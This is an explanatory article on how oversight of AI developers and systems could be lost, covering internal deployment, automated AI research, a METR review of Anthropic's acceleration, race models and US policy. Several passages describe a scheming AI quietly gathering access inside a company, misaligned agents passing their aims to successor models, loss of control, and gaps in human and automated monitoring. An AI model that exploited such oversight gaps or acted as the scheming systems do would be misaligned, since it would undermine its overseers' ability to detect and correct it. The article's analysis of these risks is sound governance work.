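# Scenarios of AI development without oversight, and their use in explaining catastrophic risk

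## What does it mean for AI to develop without oversight, and what is a scenario?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to see what an AI developer or AI system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. AI develops without oversight when nobody has that ability. Researchers who study catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm to whole societies or to humanity, ask how people could lose oversight as AI grows more powerful. They have no past catastrophe of this kind to study, so much of their work takes the form of scenarios. A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go, offered for examination and not necessarily as a prediction.

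Someone overseeing an AI system may be able to see what it does, judge it or stop it without being able to do all three. A regulator may read every safety report a company publishes but have no power to halt anything, while an engineer may be able to switch a system off but not understand what it is doing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) presents an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Intentions are easy to overlook, but a bored reviewer with full access and authority still misses things. Human oversight also cannot address every risk, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as one safety layer within a larger system of risk management. Losing oversight removes the chance to catch a mistake, but a catastrophe still requires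 a person or system to make one.

### Three layers of oversight

Three groups of people can oversee an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Outside oversight comes from people who do not answer to the developer: regulators, courts, auditors and independent evaluators. In-house oversight comes from people who do, such as safety officers, security committees and the chief executive, who decide whether a project goes ahead. The третья group oversees the AI system itself by watching what it does, approving its actions or switching it off. These layers depend on one another. For example, *Trust but Verify* (2026), by the research group GovAI, describes California's frontier AI law as relying on companies to design their own safeguards and giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

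Any of these layers can be absent, exist only on paper or act too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no governance of the AI systems that companies use internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to outside oversight on paper. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work dropped out of the scope midway. Oversight may also come too late. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *United States* (Tam, November 2026), a survey of American law. The leading companies expect to have AI systems running all of their AI research, with no human involved, between 2027 and 2028.

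Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that senior staff at AI companies still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. This human veto would disappear if AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, began to grant those approvals. It is only nominal when staff approve work they cannot follow, and companies have already reported that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Internal review can also be too slow. Anthropic's staff read about 50 records of AI activity a week, so they would need 100 weeks to clear an incident that raised 5,000 alarms. Pistillo and colleagues, who give this example,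 acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, which implies that those 50 records come from a total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore read at most one record in a million, and no human checks the rest. (The figures come from the company's voluntary reports and cover only its most-used internal platform.) A human check can also be a formality. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives the example of military targeting, where officers approved the outputs of an AI-assisted system in as little as twenty seconds without examining how it had classified anybody. In other cases the check comes too late. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the company did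 not stop the run until 2.5 hours later.

Regulators cannot tell on their own which internal systems a company has or what those systems can do. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) puts it, "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

### From frontier models to superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. Because the frontier moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or training computation. Internal deployment is a developer's use of these models inside the company, either before releasing them or without ever releasing them. It already happens on a large scale. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

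Much of what those agents do is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The degree of automation varies. By Anthropic's own count, AI "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. On this scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve.

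Automated AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less through a feedback loop. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems, and the cycle repeats. Discoveries tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, which works against the loop.

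Once AI does all the research, the balance is measured by r, the "returns to research effort". Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

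That condition is very uncertain. Shortages of computing power or data could slow the loop, as could tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that last for months. Chan and colleagues themselves call the evidence preliminary and judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many researchers reject the idea altogether.

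An intelligence explosion could end in superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, can occur at any level of ability. A superintelligence could instead do exactly what its owners want, but that is also a worry. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could erode the checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government, though they call such effects uncertain. Misalignment makes oversight important because developers have no dependable way to prevent it or test for it. A misaligned agent working on AI research could pass its aims on to the next model, and that model to the one after. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors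 Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

### Scenarios and their neighbours

There are several kinds of claims about where AI development without oversight leads. Readers often confuse them, although the claims mean different things and can be wrong in different ways.

| Kind | What the author claims | What would show it wrong |
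|---|---|---|
| Forecast | An event has a stated probability, or will happen by a stated date | The date passes without the event, or events over many forecasts turn out more or less frequent than the probabilities implied |
| Scenario | Events could follow one another in this way | A step that could not follow from the one before, or an actor who would not behave so |
| Threat model | A certain mechanism could produce a certain harm | A broken link in the mechanism, or a defence that blocks it |
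| Tabletop exercise | People in these roles, with this information, may react like this | Other players react quite differently, or the rules forced the result |
| Fiction | Nothing about the actual future | Nothing; it can only fail as a story |

Forecasts can be tested most rigorously. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the results over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. In its case for scenario planning, the research organisation Convergence Analysis reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, only slightly better than that baseline. In a separate tournament, trained forecasters and subject experts argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI, but their views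 did not converge. Convergence Analysis concludes that scenarios should complement forecasts, partly because a good scenario shows which questions are worth forecasting.

A threat model has a mechanism and a harm but, unlike a scenario, needs no characters or dates. It is close to what this field calls a pathway, a chain of causes leading from the present to a given outcome, which many stories may share. In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AI systems and react to unfolding events. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite Dark Winter, a 2001 game about a smallpox attack on the United States. The game exposed a lack of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. People could learn from it without believing that the attack was likely. Montgomery and Nelson call this possibilistic thinking because it focuses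 on an event's impact when its probability is tiny or unknown.

A scenario is held to a weaker standard than other serious accounts of the future because it claims only that something could happen. A different outcome does not refute it. Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 story of a race to superintelligence, also give dates and probabilities, and those parts have to meet the standard for forecasts.

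### From RAND to Shell

Leo Rosten, a Hollywood screenwriter who also worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, borrowed the word "scenario" from film. It was a slightly outdated term for the outline of a proposed film, according to the blog post *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (Mechanical Dolphin, 2024). Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known strategist of nuclear war, made scenarios into a method. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the method to a distinction that Kahn and Irwin Mann drew in the 1950s between statistical uncertainty, which concerns random variation and can be calculated, and "real uncertainty", which arises because people hold different assumptions and want different things. No computer, then or since, could remove real uncertainty by calculation.

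For Kahn, a scenario showed how a hypothetical situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Anyone interested in oversight will want to know what the actors could do. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn and Anthony Wiener insisted that a scenario is not a tool for prediction. It had to begin from a reasonable version of the present, and its decision-makers had to behave plausibly.

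Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell who knew Kahn's work, observed in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and they fail in upheavals, when a company needs them most. An early trial of scenarios in France combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four possible futures, but it didn't help anyone make decisions. A later set for Shell's top management was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but it was just as ineffective. Wack concluded that scenarios work only if they change managers' assumptions about how the world works.

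The purpose throughout was to prepare for several futures instead of betting on one, and Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise describes Shell's practice as never really about prediction. The introduction to Wack's article credits the method with preparing Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Fosbrook, after working through the archives, calls a direct connection to better strategy or financial success questionable, and argues that much of the method's reputation came from a business press with an interest in selling it. The history of scenario planning is rather poor evidence that the method works, though it is good evidence that serious organisations found it worth doing.

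### Exploring and persuading

Scenarios can be used to explore or to persuade. An author who is exploring does not yet know where the story leads, and succeeds by finding a branching point or a gap that nobody had noticed. Persuasion starts from a conclusion and succeeds when an audience comes to share it. Kahn and Wiener listed both uses among the method's advantages without separating them. They wrote that scenarios force the analyst to deal with details he could avoid in an abstract discussion, and that they call attention to neglected possibilities, "sometimes dramatically and persuasively".

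One text often attempts both, for two reasons. The detail an analyst needs to test each step also makes the story vivid, and a discovery about the future is of little use until somebody with the power to act absorbs it, as Wack found with Shell's managers. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) adds that an account that satisfies specialists is not enough for the public. Reaching a wider audience, especially to bring about change, requires a broader narrative that helps people see themselves in the future it describes.

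Exploration and persuasion still call for different kinds of scenario. Exploration benefits from several branches and openly unresolved questions, whereas a persuasive story is easier to follow if it has a single storyline and a clear cause. Kahn and Wiener considered plausibility a great virtue in a scenario but warned against keeping only to the most plausible course of events, because history regularly takes courses that observers would have dismissed. An author who needs to be believed has a strong incentive to leave out those less plausible branches.

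## What can outsiders see of AI development at the end of 2026, and what stays hidden inside companies?

Most of what outsiders know about the AI systems inside a company comes from the company itself. Laws now require some of this disclosure. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further and let independent researchers study its internal data for eleven weeks. The researchers concluded that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted much of their evidence.

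### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and fining developers. A Code of Practice, which developers may sign, sets out how to comply.

In the United States, the binding rules come from states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. In November, Mother Jones described requirements for independent audits as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and "congressional wrangling". Later that month, *AI #196*, on the blog thezvi, reported that senators were still calling for action on AI.

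| Rules | Dates | Main duties or promises | What outsiders still do not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | A general safety and security framework; reports of serious incidents | A detailed report on each internal model, which is due only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Quarterly summaries of internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
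| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Registration; quarterly summaries of internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | The test data, and a list of the company's internal systems |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit | Any audit before 2028 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | A legal means of enforcing the promise |

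The entries for the EU, California and New York follow *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which describes the rules as they stood in January 2026. *Internal Deployment Gaps* finds no independent verification mechanism in either state law, but GovAI says California's law gives government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. Both can be true only if officials may check a claim but are not required to. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, while New York's had no such protection. This matters because whistleblowers are one of the few sources of information that management does not control.

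### Rules designed for products

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* traces these weaknesses to lawmakers' decision to borrow their approach from product regulation. Under that approach, legal duties begin when a company launches a product, and any harm is expected to happen among customers. An AI system that a company uses only for its own research is never launched. The paper identifies three resulting gaps: unclear scope, checks tied to fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information.

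The rules do not always make clear whether they cover a purely internal system. The EU Act probably does, since a developer can put a system "into service" for its "own use". The Act's research exemption applies only to systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, but a company could argue that this includes a system that does only AI research. The California and New York laws mention internal use explicitly, but some of their duties depend on terms such as "extensively", which neither law defines. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require tests for "loss-of-control scenarios" but allow enforcement only once a company releases a system.

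*AI Behind Closed Doors* is more hopeful about the wording. It reviewed more than 20 legal texts, both enacted and proposed, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. A regulator could therefore argue that the word covers internal systems, though a company's lawyers could argue for a narrower reading.

The timing of checks is also difficult. A company that sells a model has reason to keep each version stable, which gives an assessor something fixed to test, but it can retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems whenever it likes. Under the EU's rules, a developer must reassess a model after a "material" change, but the developer decides what counts as material. The two state laws do not specify which changes require a new disclosure between reports.

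A quarterly report on Anthropic's models could be out of date within weeks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that carried out the eleven-week study, learned of three recent models that the company had not released. Their training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

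Regulators' lack of information is the hardest gap to close, because it hides the other two. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. None of this happens with an internal model. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which companies to investigate. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts this with nuclear power and medicine, where regulators can see what is happening well before anything reaches the public. American nuclear inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and medical companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

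### From a model kept in-house to a hidden lead

A company that trains a model better at AI research than anything on the market might not sell access to it straight away. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives two reasons. The model can do the work of AI researchers, the company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so using it internally helps the company extend its lead. Secrecy also keeps competitors from learning what the model can do. Some systems might only ever be used inside the company.

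The internal version of a model is often less restricted than the one customers get. Companies commonly use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let an internal system read the company's code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An outside customer's chatbot has none of these permissions, which make the internal system useful as a researcher but would also make a mistake or a hidden aim damaging. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that no single checkpoint, such as an output review or a periodic audit, captures the combined risk when one system can alter the others it depends on.

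The system then speeds up the company's research, while outsiders still judge the company by its released models. If research runs at twice its former speed, a six-month delay before release hides progress that would once have taken a year. A regulator who tests only released models will correctly conclude that they cannot do certain things, while the company is already using a model that can.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* analyses two possible outcomes, one of which is loss of control. A company might unknowingly use a "scheming" AI system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, in its research. The system could gather access and resources through that work unnoticed. The danger is greater if the company also replaces its safety researchers with such systems, because the people best placed to notice the problem would no longer be checking.

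The other outcome is that the company accumulates power undetected, which could happen even if its AI is aligned. If an intelligence explosion took place inside the company, its leaders would have capabilities that no government knew about and no law constrained. The report suggests that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. Runaway progress contributes to both outcomes because it gives outsiders less time to discover what the company has.

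The weakest step in this pathway is the assumption that companies will stop releasing their best models. They had not stopped by the end of 2026; thezvi noted that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November. Companies need the money from selling models to train the next ones. But a delay of some months would be enough for the pathway if research inside the companies were moving fast enough. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also acknowledges that, when it appeared in 2025, there was no public evidence on how carefully companies check their internal systems.

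### What METR found at Anthropic

For most of 2026 outsiders had to estimate that speed from whatever companies published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially.

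Another attempt started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what this implied about a researcher's total output, since coding is only part of the job. He argued that if each line was as good as before, standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he noted that the AI model Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had. The result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, which nobody outside the company could test.

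METR then got access to Anthropic. Four of its researchers worked on the study for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Mother Jones. METR published the report on 5 November, and the blog thezvi quotes it at length. The researchers received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, internal staff surveys, and records of how much code the company wrote and how much it spent on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a few cases, refused to hand over information.

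METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The best-documented support for this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of METR's team disagreed about how to read the evidence but still settled on a doubling.

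METR was less certain about the cause. It was confident that Anthropic had not increased its training computation faster than before. It estimated that the use of AI accounted for around 80 percent of the current acceleration, but this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help, instead of twice. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

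People were still running the research at Anthropic. Staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them rather than contributing on its own. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that this might change soon.

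Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

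METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months and found no sign of significant limits in training methods, computing power or data. But it said that it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's unofficial German translation of the report, lists METR's reasons. Anthropic's index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had at times understated the growth of real-world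 effects.

Research that OpenAI published the same month suggests a smaller effect, based on what Mother Jones calls richer data than METR's report contained. On a measure similar to the index, progress sped up only slightly, even though many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The effect may really differ between the two companies, or AI may be useful to researchers without making the whole company much faster. Either way, one company's figure should not stand for the whole industry.

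METR's study supports the claim that outsiders' information is out of date and understates the pace of AI development. Anthropic had published an estimate of a 1.7-times speedup in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. That gap is small, and 1.7 lies well within METR's confidence interval. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 provides stronger evidence. METR read both the public and private versions and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to thezvi, even people who study the question professionally had not expected much acceleration. METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

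### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Thezvi notes that this included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

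Readers can examine the figures from Anthropic's index, but not the internal evidence that METR found most persuasive. Even that evidence might not have settled the matter. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, according to the translation by uncutnews.ch, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

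Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the risks worse.

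The second reason is serious, because if METR is right about the danger of faster progress, publishing the methods for achieving it would be reckless. But this is a reason to keep the details from competitors and the general public, not from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. The commercial reason is also harder to assess because Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public that same month.

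### Access by invitation

Critics had already questioned whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In October 2026, that page listed 22 assessments, 19 of which METR had carried out in partnership with a company. The other three, done without any company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. American companies can decide whether an assessment with internal access to their closed models happens.

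METR and Anthropic also have personal ties. One co-author of the November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that people in this position must step aside. It told Mother Jones that it considers minimising such pressures extremely important, and reported that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time. These ties don't show that METR softened its findings, and the report contradicts Anthropic's public account of its own speed, which is some evidence that METR did not. But readers cannot check the findings against the evidence, so they have to consider the relationship instead.

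Defenders of the arrangement can point out that without Anthropic's invitation there would have been no external estimate based on internal data, and nobody outside would have known that the August report understated the acceleration. McCandlish argued that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture and are better placed to draw attention to situations like this one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did so at once. She judged from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic said it would publish its own assessment in the coming weeks.

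Cotra thought that the debate needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". A sceptic of the intelligence explosion said that the report "is missing too much". People on opposite sides of the argument thus wanted more evidence, which only the company could supply.

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company for an extended period but do not answer to it. He named METR as a suitable organisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of independent evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff this kind of access to its premises and researchers. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week study and more permanent.

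Embedded evaluators could close part of the information gap that periodic reports leave, because someone who is present every week can notice a new model when the company starts using it, without waiting for a quarterly summary. Anthropic compares the role to that of bank examiners, but Mother Jones judges that the arrangement falls far short of examiners' standards of independence. The law gives examiners the right to enter a bank, while METR's staff are at Anthropic under a company policy that Anthropic could change. The published arrangement also gives the evaluators no power to stop anything.

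Other proposals would depend less on companies admitting visitors. In November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had improved over time. It asked other companies to do the same and suggested using the measure to track the pace of progress, thezvi reports. A shared measure would make companies easier to compare, though each would still be reporting on itself. The writer Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants legislators to obtain the unredacted METR report by subpoena. A subpoena would not need the company's consent, and the report would give legislators the evidence as it stood in October 2026, when Anthropic had just finished training another model.

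## How could competition between companies and states remove oversight?

Checking an AI system takes time, and a company that stops to check may lose its lead to one that doesn't. If every company fears this, all of them may skip checks that each would prefer to keep. Governments can skip checks for the same reason when they see AI as a contest between countries.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can gain ground by taking fewer precautions. Outside tests, audits and approvals all take time, so they are among the precautions a team might drop. The model has five quantities:

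- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by cutting precautions.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

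The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

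Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 40 percent chance of seeing its rival succeed, which it values at 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the follower could have overtaken it with a safety level just under 0.4 and done better than by staying behind. The leader therefore takes a 60 percent risk of disaster to stay in front. With a lead of 0.5, it could have taken every precaution.

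The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with µ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader has most reason to cut precautions when it knows that a rival is close behind.

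This last result is a problem for anyone who wants companies to publish more about their progress, but it covers only what rivals know about each other, so it doesn't apply to what a regulator learns in confidence. A later model also supports openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a slower pace. Companies that agree to slow down need to see that the others are doing so, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and make no agreements.

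### What the model leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, one team takes the whole prize, and everyone knows exactly how risky each choice is. Real developers build one AI system after another and react to each other, so *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds. Developers who skip precautions move faster and save money, but they alone risk a setback that wipes out their gains, whereas a disaster in the earlier model ruins the outcome for everybody.

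Real people may not behave like the model's perfectly rational teams either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race of this kind responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that competition leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, although a game can't show how executives would act with a company and perhaps many lives at stake.

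The model also has no government. Suppose a regulator in the worked case forces both teams to take every precaution. The leader still wins because it is more skilled, and no disaster can happen. The leader's expected value rises from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Both should therefore welcome a rule binding on both, even though the leader would be worse off following it alone. But a government can bind only the companies within its reach, and if it is competing with another government, it faces the same choice as the teams.

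### Four ways governments could respond

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four trajectories for the politics of advanced AI and rates each on four dangers, including the world getting stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and expect humanity to lose control if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

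| Trajectory | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Leave development to companies, with few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states threaten to disrupt each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
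| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous development, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and a reader who thinks misalignment is easier to prevent would lower several of them. Barnett and Scher favour the halt, though they accept that it would be hard to implement and that governments could use an off switch for authoritarian ends.

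### Rules weakened or never passed

The Light-Touch trajectory can continue because a government believes a rival is close behind. Companies and officials argue that safety rules would let the rival take the lead, so the government declines to pass new rules and may try to repeal existing ones. Oversight then depends on the companies' own promises, which they have to keep while competing with each other.

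When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China. In November he told leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). Days earlier, his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in other countries. Both policies make sense if the aim is to win a race, since the first spares American companies from regulation and the second slows their rivals.

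Removing existing rules has proved harder. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

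The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled. The replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law even though the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

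Saving money is another motive for weakening rules, besides fear of China. CCIA also argues for overriding state AI laws on this ground, estimating that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. A government could therefore drop its rules even without a foreign rival, and an agreement with China might not be enough to stop it.

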